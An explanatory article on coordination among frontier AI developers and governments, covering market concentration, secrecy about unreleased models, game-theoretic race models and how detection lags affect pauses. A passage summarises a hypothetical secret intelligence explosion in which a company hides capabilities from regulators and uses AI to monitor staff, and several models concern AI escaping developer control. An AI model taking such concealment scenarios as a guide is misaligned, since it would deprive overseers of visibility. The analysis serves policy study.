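# Coordination among AI developers and governments, and how far safety measures can be verified

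## The developers, the governments and the kinds of secrecy

Coordination among AI developers is the effort by companies and governments that build advanced AI to agree on limits to what they build and how fast, and on what precautions to take. It centres on frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. At the end of 2026, almost all of them are companies, and almost all of those are American or Chinese. They compete for customers and investors, while their governments compete for economic and military advantage. Outsiders see only part of the work.

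A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, chips process a huge amount of text and other data and adjust the weights until the model does its tasks well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both training and inference use compute, which developers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023. It puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to the *AI Index Report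 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so most leading companies keep them on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are called "open-weight", and nobody can recall them once they are published. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, for example to write code or run experiments, before or without a public release. Models can also do damage during internal deployment, as incidents in 2026 showed.

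### Who builds frontier models

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its table from late May 2026 gives a fair picture of the field, although the list of models is more out of date than the list of companies.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 |
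| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | April 2026 | 150 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order among the four American companies means little. A longer list would include xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and ByteDance. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) quoted a fund manager who would not say that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

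How many developers there are, and which country has more, depends on what one counts. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which includes models that meet Epoch's thresholds for citations or training cost, among other routes. The list has 95 models from 2025: 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from a few other places. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. The country totals also depend on how models are assigned to countries. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where one of its authors has an institution, so a joint project can count twice, and Epoch lists Google DeepMind under the United States although its headquarters are in London.

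A second count, also from Epoch's data, reverses the order. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 164 "frontier" models from 2025, of which Chinese organisations had released 79 (48 percent) and American ones 68 (41 percent). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines "frontier" models as those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. It is hard to see how 164 models could have met that definition in a single year, and the total is well above Stanford HAI's 95 notable models. Akimitsu's sample probably includes models down to roughly Epoch's "large-scale" threshold of 10²³ FLOP. That is a five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* equates it with a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The count is therefore good evidence that Chinese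 organisations build a great many models, but weak evidence about who leads.

Counting organisations is also difficult. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, began their survey of the industry with a list of 36 major model providers, which they used as starting points for a web search rather than as a ranking. The list includes Midjourney, which makes images, and Snowflake, a data company, but omits Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the strongest Chinese developers in the table above. A 2020 survey by Seth Baum and colleagues covered a different population, projects that aimed at general AI.

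For coordination, the more useful number may be how many major parties would have to agree. This can be estimated with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration calculated by squaring each participant's share, adding the squares, and multiplying by 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same concentration. Akimitsu's index by developer was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some 20 equal firms. By country, the shares of 48 and 41 percent give an index of roughly 4,040, or two and a half equal countries. Both figures depend on a loose definition of "frontier", and counting only the companies with the best models would give far fewer than 20. The difference is still large enough that an agreement among companies needs many more parties than one among governments, which mainly needs two. That could change slowly,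 since Stanford HAI also reports that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning national capacity of their own.

### How far the followers trail

Epoch AI found that every model to set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a much closer contest, in which the lead had switched between American and Chinese models several times since early 2025 and Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) falls between these accounts. It found that the best American models were still slightly ahead, partly because of more compute, but that the gap had narrowed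 dramatically in 2025.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a lead of a few percent on a test can take months to close. Months are the better unit here because a leader that slows down gives up time.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is separate from the national gap, but the two overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, Epoch put the open-weight gap at an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available by then and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method is generous to open-weight models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

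Four months may be a low estimate. The average gap in score was eight points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points correspond to about seven months of progress. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. It adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that its data are imperfect.

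Results for single skills are similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking and cyber defence. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills in October was six to seven months, and its *Open-weight models* listed no newer overall figure by late November. Half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the gap, but it excludes models that developers have kept hidden, because nobody else can score them.

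### Three degrees of concealment

Developers vary in how much they keep secret, even about AI products on sale. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models or how long training took. Outsiders can at least use and test those models. Three deeper kinds of concealment matter more for agreements.

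The mildest kind of secrecy is an undisclosed model inside a known company, where the company hides either the model's existence or what it can do. An unreleased model is not necessarily undisclosed. Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, for example, but its existence is public. Epoch states that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Axios reported in August 2026 that the frontier laboratories had stronger unreleased systems, some of them "deemed too sensitive for public release". Neither source establishes how many such systems there are or how much more capable they are than released models.

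*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems speed up its research so much that their capabilities advance rapidly within months, while the public sees only weaker products. The company might want secrecy to keep rivals from redoubling their efforts, or to keep its government from shutting it down or taking it over. It could replace many of its researchers with AI workers, which cannot leave the building or contact journalists, and use other AI systems to monitor the remaining staff.

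The author concedes that employees leak, investors want to see products, foreign intelligence services pay attention, and huge data centres are visible from space. But the data centres would mostly have been built already, and one that serves customers looks much like one that runs internal research. The author calls the scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". Funding seems to be the weakest part of the scenario. The essay's central guess at the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, and investors who supply that much will want to know a lot about what they are buying, though sales of weaker models could cover part of the cost.

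A known state running a classified project hides more. Other governments know that it has the chips and the ambition, but it controls access to the people and the sites. The plausible example is an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which the US-China commission made its top recommendation to Congress in November 2024. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The estimate assumes that Washington would pool private computing and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes did at their peak.

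Berg and Ho do not predict that this will happen, and they leave open how secret it would be. Their work is evidence of how large such a project could be, but not that one exists. Their project would use more chips than Stanford HAI counts worldwide and, at 7.4 gigawatts, more electricity than New York City uses on average. A state could therefore hide what such a project had built far more easily than the fact that it was building something, though a smaller classified project would leave fewer traces.

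The most complete form of secrecy is a project that outsiders do not know exists. No such project has been documented, and one hardly could be, since documenting it would reveal it. The counts above exclude such projects because Epoch adds a model to its database only when reliable documentation shows that the model exists. Our World in Data also warns that secretive models may be missing.

Unknown projects that train models some months behind the best are plausible on present evidence. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026 and that scores only slightly below GPT-5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40 percent. On those assumptions, about 1,700 chips, one ten-thousandth of the world's stock, could do the work in 100 days. This rough calculation leaves out failed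 experiments, data and skilled staff. An unknown project that leads the field is much harder to believe, because it would need far more of everything that attracts attention.

### The two problems

If a company holds back a new model for six months to test it while its rivals carry on, it may lose the entire lead described above. If they all hold back, nobody loses ground. Each party therefore wants the others to restrain themselves, but has a motive to carry on while they do. Giving in to that motive is usually called racing, which means developing at full speed because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The opposite is pacing, which means deliberately slowing or pausing so that safety work can keep up. Although six American companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Washington and Beijing have begun to talk, a party that promises to pace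 still has a motive to race.

The other problem is that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has stopped training a dangerous model or has only stopped talking about it. Verification refers to methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Inspectors who suspect an undisclosed model know which company to visit. Inspecting a classified project requires the consent of the government that classified it, and if a project is unknown, inspectors don't know where to look.

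## How the number of developers affects safety effort

Rivals put pressure on developers to race, but it is hard to test whether more rivals increase that pressure, because nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer companies. Researchers have mostly used game theory instead, assuming that each developer does what serves it best given what the others do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In most of their models, danger increases with the number of developers, but the reasons differ and there are exceptions.

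### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

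A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's win. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the best team's lead over the second-best. If the second team lets the leader win with safety s, it can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. Alternatively, it can cut its own precautions until it just overtakes. Since it starts Δ behind, its safety has to fall slightly below s − Δ. That is also roughly its expected payoff, because its AI would then work with that probability. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

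s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e (its lead divided by enmity), up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. It still wins at that level, so it has no reason to choose less. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

The number of teams matters because it affects the lead. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. When more teams fall within the same range, the best two tend to be closer together. With n teams the average lead is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is smaller than e, the winner never reaches complete safety, and the average risk of disaster is

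1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average lead with two teams is one sixth, which gives a risk of about 83 percent. With five teams, the average lead falls to one twelfth and the risk rises to about 92 percent.

Those figures are so high partly because µ, which represents how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, is only 0.5. At that value, the largest possible advantage in skill is worth half as much as dropping all precautions, so a race between two teams is already very dangerous. If µ is 2, the full formula gives a risk of 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five, so the three extra teams add 25 percentage points instead of eight.

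Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the percentages are only illustrations. The rule for the winner's safety is more useful. It implies that a new team adds danger only if it comes close to the leader, because the leader responds only to its nearest rival. A tenth company that is a year behind should add much less danger than a second company that is a month behind. The current leader has close rivals, with four American companies almost level at the frontier in May 2026.

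Under the formula, reducing enmity is an alternative to reducing the number of teams. In the five-team example, halving enmity lowers the risk from 92 to 83 percent, as much as removing three teams would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that all the teams valued as much as winning, losing would be half as bad, which would halve effective enmity. However, the teams have to believe the pledge will be kept, and a company that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to break it.

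### Repeated races and the least careful team

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either spends resources on precautions or skips them and moves faster. A team that skips them risks a setback that wipes out its winnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped them. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and some take them at first and then copy their rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate whichever strategy has earned more rather than calculate the best one.

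When a large prize is close, the outcome depends on how much faster careless teams are and how likely they are to suffer a setback. Suppose careless teams are v times as fast as safe ones, and a team that is always careless suffers a setback with probability p. If every team is careless, they all finish v times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so they would do better if everyone were safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/v. However, safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. In the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, all the teams would gain from safety but carelessness takes over.

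Han and colleagues found that as the number of teams grows, the upper threshold rises until the zone of voluntary safety above it disappears. A larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, and that team wins the race. Their result is for N teams in general, but a rough extension of their two-team condition puts the upper threshold at about 94 percent for five teams.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for a similar problem, in which the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites Baum and colleagues' 2020 survey, which found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But in Han and colleagues' model, teams differ in speed only because some skip precautions. Most of the 72 programmes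 had far fewer resources than a frontier developer, so skipping precautions would not have put them ahead.

Another limitation is that, in the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the careless team, although Han and colleagues report similar results when the teams share the damage and the prize is close. They measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which is why they conclude that regulation would do more harm than good below the lower threshold (33 percent in the example). People outside the race could reasonably disagree, because they would share in a catastrophe but not in the prize.

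### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The number of developers can grow because new money and chips enter the industry, or because more companies share the same amount. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the second case. In the model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

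They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical number. Firms still race when there are more, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is then negative. This can be rational if a firm expects its rivals to expose it to the danger anyway and keep the prize for themselves. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on.

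Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, but so can a cautious public developer that joins the race. The number of developers alone is therefore not enough to guide policy, because a careful entrant increases it by as much as a reckless one.

### A race with three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race among three developers. Gan's "takeoff period" begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and lets developers choose the share for capability research.

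Safety knowledge accumulates over time, and an extra year of it reduces the danger at any given level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, although it also spends longer in it.

To see how long developers would be willing to wait, Gan calculates how much each extra month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over the whole period. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone to maximise the developers' joint payoff, a month is worth waiting if it reduces this total by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires much more:

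required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which represents impatience. κ is the advantage in the contest from arriving a month earlier, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The first term grows with N because a catastrophe would hurt all the developers, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term grows with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from. For three developers, the terms come to 0.75 and about 7.5 points, so a racing developer needs about 33 times as much benefit from a month's delay as the common rule requires.

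Gan's results for different numbers of developers are as follows.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
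| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the row for three racing developers are inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation whose figures are judgments rather than measurements. Gan set the research share at 50 percent and then chose κ so that racing developers would select that share. Other assumptions include a doubling of compute every six months, an annual discount rate of 3 percent and a prize worth half of what the developers stand to gain. Gan based the effectiveness of safety research on another judgment in the same example, that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent.

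The results for other numbers of developers and for the common rule depend on these inputs. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Under the 69-month plan, developers would come close to halting capability work, spending less than a thousandth of their compute on making models more capable. The version limited to a year's delay is easier to imagine as policy, but it leaves the risk at 47 percent.

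Gan also shows that competition can undo part of an increase in safety effort. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing developers would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4.1 percent. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed. Restraint by one company also achieves little. If a single developer slowed to the common-rule level, its two rivals would cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk would still be 57 percent.

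### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that developers respond to incentives in particular ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a small version of such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

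Each of the two players represented a company and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half. In each round, each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the prize.

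Unsafe choices also put the winner at risk of losing all earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who chose Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted safer behaviour at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after the early results differed from their model.

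The 10 percent group's frequent Unsafe choices may have been reasonable. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect to earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe. At 60 or 90 percent, they could expect to earn far less, yet participants in those groups still chose Unsafe more than half the time. That fits the idea that rivalry encourages carelessness, but players in every group faced a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition.

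The finding in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, came from an exploratory analysis and has mixed support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates were in the opposite direction. The effects of a player's position and previous choices are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead.

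Players responded more clearly to what their opponent had just done. An Unsafe choice by the opponent roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, although the effect was weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. If companies copy each other in the same way, each additional rival is one more company whose carelessness could spread to the others. The experiment did not test this, because it never varied the number of players. Players also risked only private losses of a few pounds, which are a poor substitute for a shared catastrophe.

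### When more developers do not add risk

In the version of their model where each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can instead reduce risk. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the winner from a large field is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5, by their formulas, a race with five teams is safer than one with two once µ exceeds about 3.8. The risk at that point is only about 5 percent in either case, so the exception applies to races that are already fairly safe.

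Gan's results also depend on how danger grows with the number of developers. The table above assumes that, at a given research share, total danger is the same for two developers as for five. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure is greatest with three developers and declines beyond that, so more rivals can make each one slow down. Total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there were more sources of danger.

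Full publication is a bigger exception. If every developer immediately published all its findings about how to make models more capable, they would all work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead by moving faster. Any extra research would also bring every developer closer to danger, so each would take all of the added danger into account. Gan finds that developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, however many there were.

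The result requires much more openness than developers now practise. Even releasing a model's weights does not disclose the methods used to build it, and few developers publish their training code. Gan points out that any delay in publication restores part of the head start, as does private research. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan's model focuses on AI that escapes its developers' control, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to cause deliberate harm.

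### The dangers of a single developer

In these models, a single developer looks safe almost by definition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would gain nothing by skipping precautions. In Gan's formula, setting N to 1 removes the contest and leaves the same requirement as the common rule. These results don't establish that one developer is the best number, because the models leave out most of the reasons to fear a monopoly.

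Armstrong and colleagues focus on whether powerful AI causes a disaster and hardly consider what its owner does if it works. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust or merging projects, which makes sense if rivals' fears are exaggerated. But some enmity may be justified, because a company or government that alone controlled an AI that outperformed every human scientist might use it to seize power or make its position permanent, and no competitor would have a comparable system to resist with.

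A single developer can also be wrong about safety. If it misjudges a dangerous model, there is no independent team at the same level to notice the mistake or show that a safer method works. Its interests would also still differ from the public's. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes losses to everyone else, and a monopolist's payoff would exclude them too.

A merger within one country would not end the race either. If all the American companies joined a single project, as some proposals suggest, they would still face Chinese developers. Two competitors are enough to keep a race going. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find conditions under which two firms that are free to pause at any time both keep racing indefinitely.

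## How secrecy about rivals affects the race

Developers know little about each other's unreleased AI models, and research is divided on whether knowing more would make the race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point to the Manhattan Project, which put speed ahead of caution partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. In some theoretical models of races, secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. But Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

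### What teams know about capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability. With private information, it knows its own but not its rivals'. With public information, everyone knows everyone's, as in the version of the race described earlier. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams, where µ is again the importance of skill compared with skipping precautions:

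| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing must assume it has an average chance of winning, 1/n. If it cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times its enmity, e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

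s = µ/(en).

A team that knows it is weak has less reason to be careful, because it seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness. With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The worst races are then those in which every team happens to be weak, whereas with public information they are those in which the best two teams are close. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the best two are close, so private information is safer when skill matters a lot.

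The paper's summary, that more information means more danger, is too strong. Teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing, but when enmity and µ are both 0.5, making private knowledge public lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the no-information condition, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the relevant comparison for them is between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the model.

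### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two states in place of the teams, but let luck play a part. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, state i beats state j with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

The parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a performance lead improves the chance of winning. A leader ahead by 0.2 in performance wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 77 percent if m is 6. As m becomes very large, the leader always wins and the model reduces to the earlier one.

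When information is public, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is strong only if a small lead reliably wins. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Even in a very decisive race, public information can add little risk. At the same values of µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which cover the limiting case, give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

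It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states treat a race as decisive when they are confident about what their effort will produce. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. Developers who believe that more compute will predictably produce better models are closer to the position of the United States in 1942.

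Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer a historical case for each combination of information and distance. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four of the missiles, compared with its own 40. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Most states that accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

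These cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it, because the researchers chose them to fit it. The missile case is about a false belief, and the model does not account for bluffing. South Africa may have escaped a race because it had no close rival with the same ambition, regardless of what anyone knew about its programme.

A further extension covers cases where the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, which matters for companies that use powerful models internally. Each side then has less reason to take precautions, because it bears the whole disadvantage of slowing down but controls only part of the risk. In the no-information case with an enmity of 0.9, giving the loser as much influence over safety as the winner cuts each side's precautions by almost half, unless they would otherwise be at or near the maximum.

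### When rivals can see each other stop

Neither model lets one side respond to the other's actions, so both leave out the main reason for an agreement, which is that one party may hold back if it sees the other do so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds this possibility. It starts from remarks made in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too.

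In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, after which it can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced technology determines the hazard, the rate at which a disaster could arrive and end all profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends but the profits continue.

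A firm deciding whether to continue compares the hazard with the rate at which further progress would increase its profits. The model's ceiling is the point where the hazard reaches that rate for a firm level with a rival that has already stopped. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. If one firm stops there, the other faces a rival that will never improve, so it prefers to stop too. The first firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, because each stop leaves one fewer in the race until the last firm also prefers to stop.

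Perfect visibility therefore limits the race but does not make it safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the model's time is read as years, the hazard of a disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at 40 percent a year. If the firms always shared the market equally, the ceiling would come after about one year, and the chance of a disaster by then would be 22 percent. If a one-year lead were enough to win 73 percent of the market, the ceiling would come after about three and a half years, and the chance of a disaster by then would be 78 percent.

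The ceiling depends on stops being permanent. If firms could resume development, as real companies can, the threat of resuming might lead them to stop earlier, but it might also lead them to race past the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If powerful models remained dangerous after that, firms would weigh their gains against only the added danger from going further, so a high but steady level of danger would not stop them.

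### What a detection lag does

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. It arrives at random at a constant rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω and the probability that a stop is still undetected after time t is e^(−ωt). If ω is 2 a year, the average lag is six months. Half of all stops are detected within about four months, but 13.5 percent remain undetected after a year and 1.8 percent after two. The news is never false, but a rival may already have stopped even if no news has arrived.

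During the lag before its rival hears, a firm that stops first loses customers to a rival that keeps improving, and the danger continues because the frontier is still moving. A six-month lag is about as long as the lead that the best American models seem to have over their followers. If news travels slowly enough, stopping is no longer worthwhile against a rival that will race until it hears. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

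The critical rate depends on how much the firms stand to lose. For a simple case with a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find that endless racing is an equilibrium whenever ω is below

rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate, α is the growth in a firm's profits from its own progress, β is the damage that its rival's progress does to them, and λ is the hazard. With their values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 a year, the critical rate is 1/15, so an average lag of up to 15 years would be short enough to rule out endless racing. That sounds absurdly generous, but at this hazard two racing firms have a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much to each of them as a race. Even a small chance that the rival notices in time makes stopping worthwhile. If the hazard were 0.6 instead, the longest tolerable average lag would fall to seven years.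 More impatient firms need faster news too.

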